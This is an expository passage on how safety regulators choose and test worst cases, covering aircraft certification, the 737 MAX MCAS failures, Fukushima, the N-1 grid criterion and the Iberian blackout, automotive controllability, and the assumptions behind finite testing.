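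Its main addition concerns *latent* failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, a backup pump may have been broken for months before the main pump fails and the crew discovers the problem. The old rule let the FAA certify an aeroplane in which one latent failure and one further failure could cause a disaster, if their combined probability was low enough.

Under the new rule, the manufacturer has to eliminate significant latent failures where practical, or else shorten the time for which they stay hidden. Where two failures would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, it has to show three more things:

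- adding another layer of protection is impractical;
- once any one hidden failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe is remote, or about $10^{-5}$ per hour;
- the hidden failures that could combine with each active failure have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

Consider a backup that is broken 10% of the time and a main system that fails with a probability of $10^{-8}$ per hour. The product is $10^{-9}$, which meets the overall limit, but the aeroplane spends a tenth of its life one failure away from disaster. The 1-in-1,000 limit now excludes this design. Reversing the emphasis doesn't help. If the backup is broken only one time in a million and the main system fails once in 1,000 hours, the product is again $10^{-9}$, but a crew flying with the broken backup faces a risk of $10^{-3}$ per hour, a hundred times the permitted $10^{-5}$. A design that only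 just satisfies both new limits is also unacceptable, since

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-8},$$

which is ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. The manufacturer has to improve one system or the other by a further factor of ten.

These rules include a worst-case requirement within a probabilistic one. The average risk across a fleet can be low even when a few aeroplanes are in a very dangerous state, and the limit on the remaining risk protects the people aboard those aeroplanes.

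### How often a stick pusher may fail

Under the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (2018), if an aeroplane's natural stall is unacceptable, the probability of a stall with a failed stick pusher must be no more than $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The FAA accepts a pusher that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours as meeting this limit.

The guide does not give the probability of entering a stall, but its two figures imply one:

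$$\underbrace{10^{-5}}_{\text{stall}} \times \underbrace{10^{-4}}_{\text{pusher failed}} = 10^{-9}.$$

One stall in 100,000 hours is not especially rare, since the imaginary fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes would enter about 30 stalls a year. The pusher would work in all but one case in 10,000.

The pusher may fail as often as once in 1,000 hours if the aeroplane would meet the stall requirements with it switched off and it only makes the stall easier to identify. This is ten times the rate otherwise allowed, because flight tests have shown that pilots can recover from the stalls.

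The multiplication assumes that the stall and the pusher failure are independent. Without that assumption, the calculation is

$$P(\text{stall and failed pusher}) = P(\text{stall}) \times P(\text{failed pusher} \mid \text{stall}),$$

where the last term is the probability that the pusher has failed *given that the aeroplane is stalling*. Flights that end in a stall are not a random sample of flights. Ice, for example, can spoil the airflow over the wing and also block the small vane that measures the wing's angle to the air. If one stall in 100 occurred with the pusher disabled by the same ice that caused it, the combined probability would be $10^{-7}$, a hundred times over the limit, even though the pusher still failed only once in 10,000 hours overall.

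The design can also link failures. Transport aeroplanes commonly have a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall. The FAA lets designers use the warning system to switch on the stick pusher, which is meant to stop a stall, as long as the pusher still meets its reliability limit. If such a warning system fails, the pilot loses both the warning and the pusher. Where the aeroplane gives no clear natural warning, the FAA limits loss of the artificial warning to $10^{-5}$ per hour, which manufacturers normally achieve with two independent systems.

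The risk also depends on how long a failure goes unnoticed. A pusher that fails once in 10,000 hours has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing during any given hour. But if nobody notices the failure for 100 hours, the chance that the pusher is already broken rises to about 1 in 100, and the probability that it is broken and the aircraft stalls rises to $10^{-7}$. The FAA therefore expects a check before take-off and a cockpit warning when the system fails, and the figure of $10^{-9}$ depends on both.

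A pusher can also act when it should not, and the permitted probability again depends on the harm:

- ordinary unwanted operation: no more than $10^{-5}$ per hour, and never from a single failure;
- operation that would exceed the greatest loads expected in service: $10^{-7}$;
- operation that would exceed the loads the structure must withstand without breaking: $10^{-9}$;
- operation that could cause a catastrophic collision with the ground: $10^{-9}$, unless the designer limits the push so that this cannot happen.

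Switching the pusher off near the ground is not normally an acceptable way to meet the last requirement, because a stall there is dangerous. The FAA has accepted a sudden push of 50 to 80 pounds, strong enough that a pilot is unlikely to resist it. Both pilots must also be able to disconnect the pusher quickly.

Designers cannot usually reduce missed stalls and false activations with the same change. Suppose a pusher has two sensors, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing a stall and a 1-in-1,000 chance of reporting one falsely. If either sensor can trigger the pusher, it misses a stall only when both do, or one time in a million, but its chance of a false push is about 2 in 1,000. If both sensors must agree, the two figures change places. (This arithmetic also assumes independence.)

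### Handling grades for rare combinations

A stick pusher either works or doesn't, but many other failures make an aeroplane harder to control without making it unflyable. Electronic flight controls complicate this because software shapes how the aeroplane responds to the pilot. The FAA found many of its older handling rules unsuitable for these controls, so it developed the Handling Qualities Rating Method to decide how well such an aeroplane must fly in each combination of circumstances.

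Pilots fly a defined task, such as holding a course or recovering from a steep bank, and give the aeroplane one of three grades. It is *satisfactory* if they meet the full standard with routine effort, and *adequate* if they can continue safely to a landing with more effort and perhaps less precision. It is *controllable*, the lowest acceptable grade, if they could not safely finish the flight in the present condition but can get back to one in which they could.

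The required grade depends on three probabilities: that the aeroplane is in a given part of its flight envelope, that it meets a given level of turbulence, and that the flight-control failure under test occurs. The envelope probability is 1 for the normal envelope, $10^{-3}$ for the operational envelope, where warnings begin, and $10^{-5}$ for the limit envelope, at the edge of what the design or its protections allow. Light, moderate and severe turbulence have the same three values. Engineers multiply the envelope, turbulence and failure probabilities and drop any combination whose product is below $10^{-9}$.

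They call the flight condition improbable if the failure and envelope probabilities alone multiply to less than $10^{-5}$. The FAA's minimum grades for improbable flight conditions are as follows.

| Envelope | Light turbulence | Moderate turbulence | Severe turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Adequate | Controllable | Controllable |
| Operational | Adequate | Controllable | None |
| Limit | Controllable | None | None |

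Take a failure with a probability of $10^{-6}$. In the normal envelope and moderate turbulence, the product is

$$10^{-6} \times 1 \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9},$$

so the combination just stays in, and the aeroplane has to be controllable. In severe turbulence the product is $10^{-11}$, and the combination drops out. The operational envelope stays in for light turbulence only, and the limit envelope drops out altogether. Three of the nine combinations remain. A more likely failure would keep more of them, which is why the table has grades for some combinations that this failure excludes. The FAA adds that pilots need not fly every combination that has a grade.

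Multiplying probabilities as if conditions were independent can also exclude a combination that pilots are likely to meet. Severe turbulence and the limit envelope each have a probability of $10^{-5}$, which gives $10^{-10}$ for the two together, so engineers would never test them even on an aeroplane with nothing wrong. But pilots caught in severe windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, are trained to pull the nose up towards the limit. Given the windshear, the probability of being near the limit is close to 1. The FAA's guide tells engineers to raise the envelope probability in such cases, which returns the product to $10^{-5}$ and puts the combination back in the test programme. This correction works only for connections that somebody has recognised, and the guide asks engineers to look for "obvious" ones.

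Unlike the spin matrix, this method considers only sufficiently likely combinations of conditions when determining the worst case. A mistaken probability can therefore exclude the critical condition before anyone has tested it in flight.

### How long a pilot takes to respond

The severity classes depend on a prediction of how the crew will cope. A failure is minor if the response is well within the crew's capabilities, and hazardous if the workload is so great that they cannot be relied on. Engineers who agree on how the machine will behave may therefore still classify the same failure differently if they expect different responses from the pilots. The permitted probability is 10,000 times lower for a catastrophic failure than for a major one, and the rule that no single fault may cause the failure applies only to the catastrophic class.

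When engineers assess the effects of an unwanted push from a stick pusher, the FAA has them assume that the pilot starts to correct it three seconds after recognising it in climb, cruise or descent. They may assume one second during take-off and final approach, when pilots are more alert. Neither delay includes the time the pilot takes to recognise the push. A pilot who takes twenty seconds to work out what is wrong and two more to react has met the three-second assumption, although the aeroplane has been diverging for twenty-two seconds.

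The same guide treats oxygen masks differently. Crew members must be able to put one on within five seconds, and the FAA notes that human performance varies, so each test needs at least five attempts. The average time must be no more than five seconds, and at least 80% of the attempts must individually meet that limit. The person wears glasses and starts with one hand on the control wheel and the other on the throttles. Much of the difference is probably because it is much easier to time someone putting on a mask than to time a pilot's response to a failure that is supposed to be a surprise. A test subject who knows that something is about to fail will recognise the failure sooner.

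### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software to the 737 MAX because the aeroplane's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled at steep angles to the oncoming air. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated such an angle. It used only one sensor at a time. At low speed, it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. If the sensor still indicated a steep angle, MCAS could move the tail again five seconds after the pilot stopped counteracting the movement with the trim switches.

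On 29 October 2018 a false reading activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. Regulators around the world then grounded the aeroplane.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in the normal flight envelope as a major hazard. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it by pulling on the control column and promptly trim away the extra force. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure for runaway tail trim and switch off the electric motor. FAA guidance permitted these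 assumptions.

To test how pilots would respond to an MCAS failure, Boeing moved the tail in a simulator as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots felt the control column grow heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and watched the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service, because it reasoned that a pilot should respond to a moving tail in the same way whatever the cause.

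But in both accidents the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which kept warning of a stall that was not happening, and made the captain's and first officer's instruments disagree about speed and altitude. The crews had several alarms to interpret, each with its own procedure, while MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose. The NTSB found that they did not respond in the ways Boeing and the FAA had assumed. Boeing had tested the right failure condition, but under circumstances that were too mild. It varied the movement of the tail but left out the alarms and conflicting instruments that a pilot would face while having to notice that movement.

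Pilots could sometimes recover from an unwanted MCAS activation. The night before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aeroplane. With a third pilot in the cockpit to help, they switched off the electric trim and completed the flight with the stick shaker still running. That crew was unusually well staffed, so its success is limited evidence of what Boeing could safely assume about any crew. The Ethiopian pilots also switched off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand. They switched the power back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

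The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the plane's MCAS software in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing noted that pilots typically responded in about four seconds and kept its less severe classification of the failure. If pilots sometimes need ten seconds, a worst-case test has to cover that slow response. Treating the failure as catastrophic would also have ruled out reliance on a single sensor.

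The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots in light of every alarm that a failure could set off, and to extend the same review to other transport aeroplanes. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking such assumptions, with help from human-factors experts. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that Boeing's certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and that the FAA knew too little about the system to judge Boeing's proposals independently. It urged manufacturers to remove hazards through design where they could and to depend less on pilots to contain them.

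The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each steep-angle event and cannot move the tail further than a pilot can counter with the control column alone. These changes made the failure rarer and easier to recover from, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 the US Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a direct command from the pilot.

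The general standard has changed less. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that its 2024 rule addresses, the latest from 2014. In the accompanying circular, the agency does tell applicants to consider the alerts the crew receives, the crew's ability to detect the fault and the mistakes the crew could reasonably be expected to make. In describing later revisions to its *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, the FAA mentions new guidance on stalls near the ground and on crosswinds, but no change to the assumed reaction times. The explicit ban on catastrophic single failures would not by itself have ruled out the original MCAS, because Boeing had classed an MCAS failure as major rather than catastrophic.

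## How nuclear, power-grid and road-vehicle rules fix their worst cases

Aviation regulators build their list of conditions from an aeroplane's approved envelope and drop combinations that are rare enough. Nuclear regulators instead name particular accidents that a plant must survive. Grid operators simulate the loss of each piece of equipment in turn. For cars that keep themselves in lane on a motorway, the United Nations uses a model of a human driver to decide which collisions the car must avoid.

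### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides reactor accidents by whether the plant must be built to survive them. Its glossary defines a *design-basis accident* as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the equipment needed to protect the public. The NRC describes *beyond design-basis accidents* as possible sequences that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. Engineers still analyse these sequences to learn how much the design can withstand.

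Many design-basis accidents are the most severe of their kind. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* lists the rupture of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel, the sudden seizure of the largest pump that circulates water through the core, and the ejection of a control rod, which normally slows the chain reaction. A plant that survives the largest break should also survive smaller ones, so one calculation can cover many break sizes.

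The rules set numerical pass marks. For example, US nuclear rules allow the metal tubes around the fuel to reach no more than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) after a loss of cooling water. Engineers have to assume that the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment happens at the same time.

A smaller break can be worse than the largest one in some respects. At the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and let water escape far more slowly than a broken main pipe would have. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. A large break would have been more violent but much easier to recognise.

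Nuclear designers also arrange protection in layers, which is called defence in depth. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes five levels in its 2015 report on the Fukushima accident. The first level prevents faults, the second corrects them before they become accidents, and the third controls the accidents in the design basis. The fourth limits the damage if an accident exceeds the design basis, and the fifth is the emergency response to a release of radioactive material. If the list of design-basis accidents contains a mistake, the fourth and fifth levels should therefore still provide protection.

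### The tsunami at Fukushima

Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's Pacific coast, was designed in the 1960s and 1970s for a tsunami 3.1 metres high, the height of a wave that reached a port in the same prefecture after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The designers had no records of large tsunamis from the Japan Trench, the fault zone directly offshore, and took this as support for the figure. The IAEA notes that engineers elsewhere commonly took the largest recorded earthquake, made it stronger and assumed it would strike at the point closest to the site. The designers of the first two reactors relied mainly on regional records and did not add this margin.

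TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, later produced higher estimates.

| Source of the figure | Tsunami height |
|---|---|
| Original design, from the 1960 wave | 3.1 m |
| Height the seawalls were built to stop | 5.5 m |
| TEPCO's estimate of 2009 | 6.1 m |
| TEPCO's trial calculation, 2007–2009 | about 15 m |
| Largest wave, 11 March 2011 | 14–15 m |

(The last two are run-up heights, measured where the water reaches furthest inland.)

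The 6.1-metre estimate came from a method that assumed no tsunami-generating earthquake would occur in the trench offshore of the plant. TEPCO raised some pump motors in response to the estimate. The trial calculation instead assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off the Fukushima coast. TEPCO and the regulator thought the result needed more study, and TEPCO asked a professional society to review it. The review was still under way when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck. The seawalls stopped the first wave, but the second went over them about ten minutes later.

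The engineers had identified the critical condition, a tsunami, and calculated its height almost exactly before it struck, but they had not decided whether to include it in the design basis. A regulator can't add every alarming trial calculation to the design basis, because some will be wrong and the protection is expensive. But TEPCO could have taken cheaper precautions while it waited, such as protecting the emergency generators from water, and the regulator did not require any.

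The earthquake also shook the plant harder than its designers had assumed, yet the IAEA found no sign that the shaking had seriously damaged the safety equipment. The designers had left generous margins against shaking but little against flooding. A seawall's protection also ends abruptly, because water that rises above the wall can reach everything behind it.

The flood disabled twelve of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators or the equipment that connected them. Two of the twelve were air-cooled and appear to have escaped damage, but their switchgear was in a flooded basement. A single cause produced failures that would have been very unlikely to occur together if they were independent, just as ice can both stall an aeroplane and disable its stick pusher. The flood defeated the first three levels of defence at once and left the operators without the power and instruments they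 needed for the fourth.

The plant could cope for eight hours on batteries if it lost mains power and its generators. The flood disabled the batteries in three of the reactor units within about 15 minutes. Outside power did not return to the first two units for nine days. The operators had no procedure for losing both generators and batteries. At Unit 1, they had just closed a valve on the cooling system, as their instructions required, and did not try to reopen it until about three hours later. The IAEA found that the operators lacked full training in how the valves behaved without power. It also judged the earlier safety analyses too optimistic about what people could do in a severe accident.

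Japan's new regulator brought in stricter rules in 2013. They require operators to reassess external hazards such as tsunamis, strengthen protection against a single cause disabling several safety functions, and prepare for damage to the reactor core.

### Power grids and the N-1 criterion

The operator of an electricity grid knows all of its generators, power lines, transformers and other elements, so the elements that could fail are much easier to list than possible tsunamis. Under the *N-1 criterion*, a grid with $N$ elements has to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them. The operator simulates each loss in turn and checks that the remaining equipment would not carry too much current, that the voltage would stay within its permitted range, and that the generators would stay in step.

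If everything stays within its limits in a given case, the operator can leave the grid as it is. Otherwise, the operator needs a remedy, such as rerouting power or changing the output of some power stations. Depending on how quickly the remedy works, the operator may have to apply it before the loss or may keep it ready for use afterwards.

A grid of 1,000 elements has 1,000 such cases. Testing every pair of losses as well would add

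$$\binom{1000}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

more. If each simulation took a second, the single losses would take about 17 minutes and the pairs nearly six days. Every combination of three would take more than five years. Demand and generation change throughout the day, so an answer that takes six days describes a grid that no longer exists.

Operators justify leaving out most pairs of failures on the grounds that two unrelated failures are unlikely to happen close together. After one line fails, they adjust the grid until it could survive another failure, so a second loss is dangerous mainly if it comes before they have finished.

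Some failures are plainly related, such as the loss of two lines that hang from the same towers. The European Union's 2017 guideline on running transmission grids calls the simultaneous loss of several elements from a common cause an *exceptional* contingency, and grid operators have to consider which of these to include in their contingency lists. This adds some of the most dangerous pairs to the list without requiring all 499,500. But as with correlated failures in aircraft, somebody has to recognise the common cause beforehand.

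### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication.

The available planning results indicate that the grid met the N-1 criterion beforehand. Power Peak Digest, in its account of the official investigation's factual findings, reports that the centres coordinating security checks between national operators had detected no N-1 violations. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, concluded that the events went far beyond what the criterion covers. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also disclosed that its daily calculations assumed all generators would meet their legal obligations.

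Those obligations matter because generators help control voltage. Alternating current moves some energy, known as *reactive power*, back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering it to customers. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

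ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. A briefing on its conclusions, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), gives the sequence:

- 12:32:57: generators producing 355 megawatts (MW) disconnected in Granada;
- 12:33:16: another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz;
- 12:33:17: another 928 MW disconnected across five provinces;
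- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid;
- 12:33:21: all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The first loss of generation was modest, about 1.4% of the 25,638 MW of Spanish demand that eventually went unserved. But those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose when they stopped. The higher voltage caused other generators to disconnect, which raised it further.

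Spain's rules left very little room for such a rise. They allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Katia Meyer-Tien notes in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The margin was therefore 5 kV at most. The panel also found that many devices that disconnect generators had settings that departed from the rules or did not suit the grid's needs.

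Other generators did little to hold the voltage down. Many wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not adjust it as the voltage changed. Conventional power stations were supposed to follow a target for reactive power at least 75% of the time, but they had no required response time, and some missed the target. Grid staff could absorb more reactive power with coils called shunt reactors, but they switched these by hand. About 58% of the coils' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

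Earlier remedies had made the grid more vulnerable. That morning, power flows had begun to swing back and forth between Spain and the rest of Europe. The Spanish and French operators damped the swings by following an agreed procedure, but this also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range at that point.

The last line of defence suits one worst case, a shortage of generation, in which it automatically cuts off customers. It activated in both countries, but ENTSO-E found that it could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Cutting off customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

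An N-1 list can include every generator that disconnected in the blackout, and the grid can still pass every case. Simulating every pair of losses can also miss the blackout if the simulation assumes that the surviving generators stay connected and control the voltage as they should. The missing case was a chain of losses, each causing the next within seconds, with generators that responded worse than assumed in the rules. A more realistic model of the equipment would have helped more than a longer list.

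Under the scale that European operators use to grade incidents, the overvoltage was not a violation. The section reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) explains that the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, and the scale counts only periods longer than 30 seconds. The blackout itself received the highest grade.

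ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind in Europe. ENTSO-E's panel recommended better voltage control, more suitable disconnection settings and defence plans that can handle rapid voltage changes. It considers the necessary technology already available, so the cascade can now be added to the list of worst cases.

### What a driver can control

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers pair each fault with a driving situation, for example sudden unwanted braking on a busy motorway. They grade how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver or someone else involved could avoid the harm (*controllability*).

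| Class | Meaning | Share of people expected to avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Together, the grades set a level, from A to D (the strictest), that determines how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop and check the system. A fault that could kill people in a very common situation requires level D if it is C3, level C if it is C2 and level B if it is C1. The standard assigns no level if it is C0. As with the aviation severity classes, engineers can lower the requirements for the same fault by expecting more of the person at the controls.

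Tests can support a controllability grade, but only weakly at the top of the scale. The standard's guidance accepts 20 test drivers who all avoid harm as reasonable evidence for C2. If only 85% of drivers could really avoid it, 20 successes in a row would have a probability of

$$0.85^{20} \approx 0.04,$$

so the test gives about 95% confidence that the true share is above 85%. It cannot establish 90% with the same confidence. To show that 99% of drivers can cope, a manufacturer would need 299 successes without a failure. In practice, a C1 grade depends largely on expert judgement. Test drivers are also likely to be more alert than someone commuting home, as with the pilots who know that a failure is coming.

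### Preventable and unpreventable cut-ins

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a motorway lane. Wagner, a researcher at the German Aerospace Centre, describes this as essentially level 3 automation, in which the car drives but a person must take over on request. The regulation first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

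With the system on, the car has to deal with emergencies without relying on a driver. The regulation requires the system to prevent any collision that a competent and careful human driver would have been able to prevent. If such a driver could not have prevented the collision, the system only has to reduce its severity.

The regulation applies this test to three situations. In a cut-in, a car from the next lane moves into the space ahead. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In the third, the car ahead brakes hard. Cut-ins are difficult because the system can't keep its distance from a car that isn't in its lane yet. At 60 km/h it must stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead, but another driver can move into that gap.

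The original driver model has a handful of parameters:

- the driver ignores sideways movement until the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane;
- the driver then takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking;
- the braking takes 0.6 seconds to build up to its maximum of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared;
- a cut-in counts as dangerous only if the *time to collision*, the gap divided by the closing speed, is under two seconds.

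Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h, and a car doing a steady 40 km/h starts to move in ahead of it. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second. The model driver loses 6.4 metres of it before braking begins:

$$5.56 \times (0.4 + 0.75) \approx 6.4.$$

While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 2.9 metres:

$$5.56 \times 0.6 - \frac{7.59 \times 0.6^2}{6} \approx 2.9.$$

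By then the closing speed has fallen to 3.28 metres per second, and full braking removes the rest of it in

$$\frac{3.28^2}{2 \times 7.59} \approx 0.7 \text{ metres}.$$

The total is 10.0 metres. If the gap is 11 metres when the other car crosses the 0.375-metre threshold, the collision is preventable. At 9 metres it is unpreventable, and the automated car may hit the other one without breaking the rule. (The calculation leaves out the slightly harder braking that the model permits once the cars are directly in line.)

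The boundary depends on the assumed driver. If the driver takes another half-second to react, the required gap grows by 2.8 metres, and the 11-metre cut-in becomes unpreventable.

The regulation's first version also contained a direct requirement for the machine. The system had to avoid a collision if, once the other car's front wheel was 0.3 metres past the lane marking, the time to collision exceeded

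$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed in metres per second. The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for the system's delay. In the example this comes to 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. The sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then, during which the gap closes by another 4 metres. So the machine has to cope with a gap of about 8.5 metres when the movement first becomes visible, somewhat less than the model driver needs. The comparison is rough, because the two rules start the clock at different points.

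The annex now includes a second driver model, which begins to brake gently as the danger grows. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* compared both models with human drivers in 38 recorded cut-ins that had nearly ended in crashes. Both models behaved rather differently from the drivers. One model generally braked later and crashed in three of the cases, so using it as the standard would class those three collisions as unpreventable, even though ordinary drivers had avoided them.

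A sample of near-crashes overstates how well people drive, because it includes only drivers who avoided a crash. Others might have crashed in the same three situations. But the regulation's benchmark driver is supposed to be competent and careful, so it should at least match drivers who got into a near-crash in the first place.

Three situations on a motorway are also far too few for a car that drives itself through a city. The UN's broader rules on automated driving systems, prepared for adoption in 2026, put more weight on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues from evidence that the system is acceptably safe. They also provide for audits of the manufacturer's safety management and reports on how the cars perform in use. The list of situations to test can then grow with experience, but the manufacturer decides much of what goes on it, and the authorities have to notice what is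 missing.

### The assumed responder

In all of these industries, a pass depends on the list and on whoever or whatever is supposed to respond. If $L$ is the list and $r$ the assumed responder, the claim behind a pass is

$$\max_{x \in L} \ell(x, r) = 0.$$

The Iberian grid could satisfy this on the assumption that its generators controlled voltage as the rules required, and still collapse because its actual generators behaved differently. At Fukushima, $L$ did not include the wave, and the operators then had to respond without the instruments and instructions that their procedures relied on.

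Assuming a slower or less skilled responder can make a safety rule either stricter or weaker. Under ISO 26262, the assumption makes a fault less controllable, which tightens the requirements on the manufacturer. It weakens the requirements on the car under Regulation 157, because more collisions count as unpreventable. A regulator who wants a margin of safety should assume a poor driver when the driver has to control a fault in the car, and an excellent one when the car has to perform as well as the driver.

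## Why a finite test set can stand for an infinite space

Even with the right worst cases and a realistic responder, tests cover only isolated points. Engineers extend the results to the untested conditions with an argument, which usually has six premises:

- engineers know every factor that can affect the result;
- each factor stays within a known range;
- the system behaves regularly between the tested points;
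- a failure needs only a few factors to combine;
- past inputs affect the system only through a limited memory;
- the system that people use is the one that engineers tested.

These are hypotheses in Bernot's sense, so engineers have to defend each one on grounds other than the tests.

### Known factors and bounded ranges

Most of the list of factors for an aeroplane comes from physics. Newton's laws relate its motion to its mass, how that mass is distributed and the forces on it. The forces depend on quantities such as airspeed, air density, the wing's angle to the air and the positions of the controls. We know without testing that the registration number painted on the fuselage has no effect.

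Software follows no such laws. A program's behaviour can depend on anything in the computer's memory, including things its testers never thought of as inputs. Some faults are hard to reproduce because they depend partly on indirect factors, such as timing or what else the computer is doing. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff (2016) found in *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors* that these faults, known as Mandelbugs, involve more factors than other faults do. They conclude that testers can locate Mandelbugs with high assurance by combining factors systematically, as long as the indirect factors are present during the tests.

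A continuous quantity always reaches a maximum on a bounded range that includes both its ends, so there is a worst case to find. On an unbounded range, it may have no maximum. For example, if the load on a wing keeps growing with speed and the speed has no limit, any test can be made more severe by increasing the speed.

The Ariane 5 rocket was lost on its first flight in 1996 because its horizontal velocity exceeded the range its software could handle, which made a numerical conversion fail. The software came from Ariane 4, which built up horizontal velocity more slowly. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) point out in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that this one condition was enough to cause the disaster. A single test at Ariane 5's velocity could have exposed the fault, which years of successful Ariane 4 flights could not reveal.

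### Regular behaviour between tests

If a system passes a test with room to spare, and its behaviour cannot change too quickly, it must also pass under similar conditions. Let $g(x)$ be a measured quantity that must not exceed a limit $c$, so that the margin at a tested condition $x$ is $m = c - g(x)$. Suppose engineers also know a number $L$ such that

$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le L\,|x - y|$$

for every other condition $y$. Then every condition within a distance of

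$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

also passes. For example, an aeroplane that rolls 9 degrees during a stall, where the limit is 15, has a margin of 6 degrees. If moving the load by one centimetre can change the roll by at most 2 degrees, one flight covers every loading within 3 centimetres of the one flown.

The number of tests needed grows very quickly with the number of factors. If each factor is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and each test covers a distance of 0.05 in either direction along every factor, one test covers a tenth of each range.

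| Factors | Tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes |
| 10 | $10^{10}$ | 317 years |

Increasing the margin helps more than using a faster computer. If engineers double the margin, each test covers twice the distance along every factor, so the ten-factor space needs $5^{10}$ tests, or about 10 million, which is less than a thousandth of the original number.

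Engineers cannot determine $L$ from the tests. They can calculate the steepest change between the points they tried, but the system may change more steeply between two points they did not try. A trustworthy value has to come from physics or from the structure of the system.

No finite $L$ exists where the response jumps. A wing's lift changes smoothly until the wing stalls, and a program can take a different branch when a number increases by one. Testers handle jumps by dividing each range into *equivalence classes* and assuming that if one value in a class works, the rest do too. Aboard the warship USS *Yorktown*, a zero in one database field made the software divide by zero, which brought down the local network and disabled the ship. Testers who put zero in the same class as the other values and tried only a 5 would have missed the fault.

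### Critical corners

Engineers need far fewer tests if they can show that the worst case lies at the ends of the ranges. Ten factors have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of minimum and maximum values, called corners, compared with the $10^{10}$ points in the table above.

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that, for one important question, four corners are enough. A system is stable if disturbances die away. Engineers can decide whether a linear system is stable from its characteristic polynomial,

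$$p(s) = a_0 + a_1 s + a_2 s^2 + \dots + a_n s^n,$$

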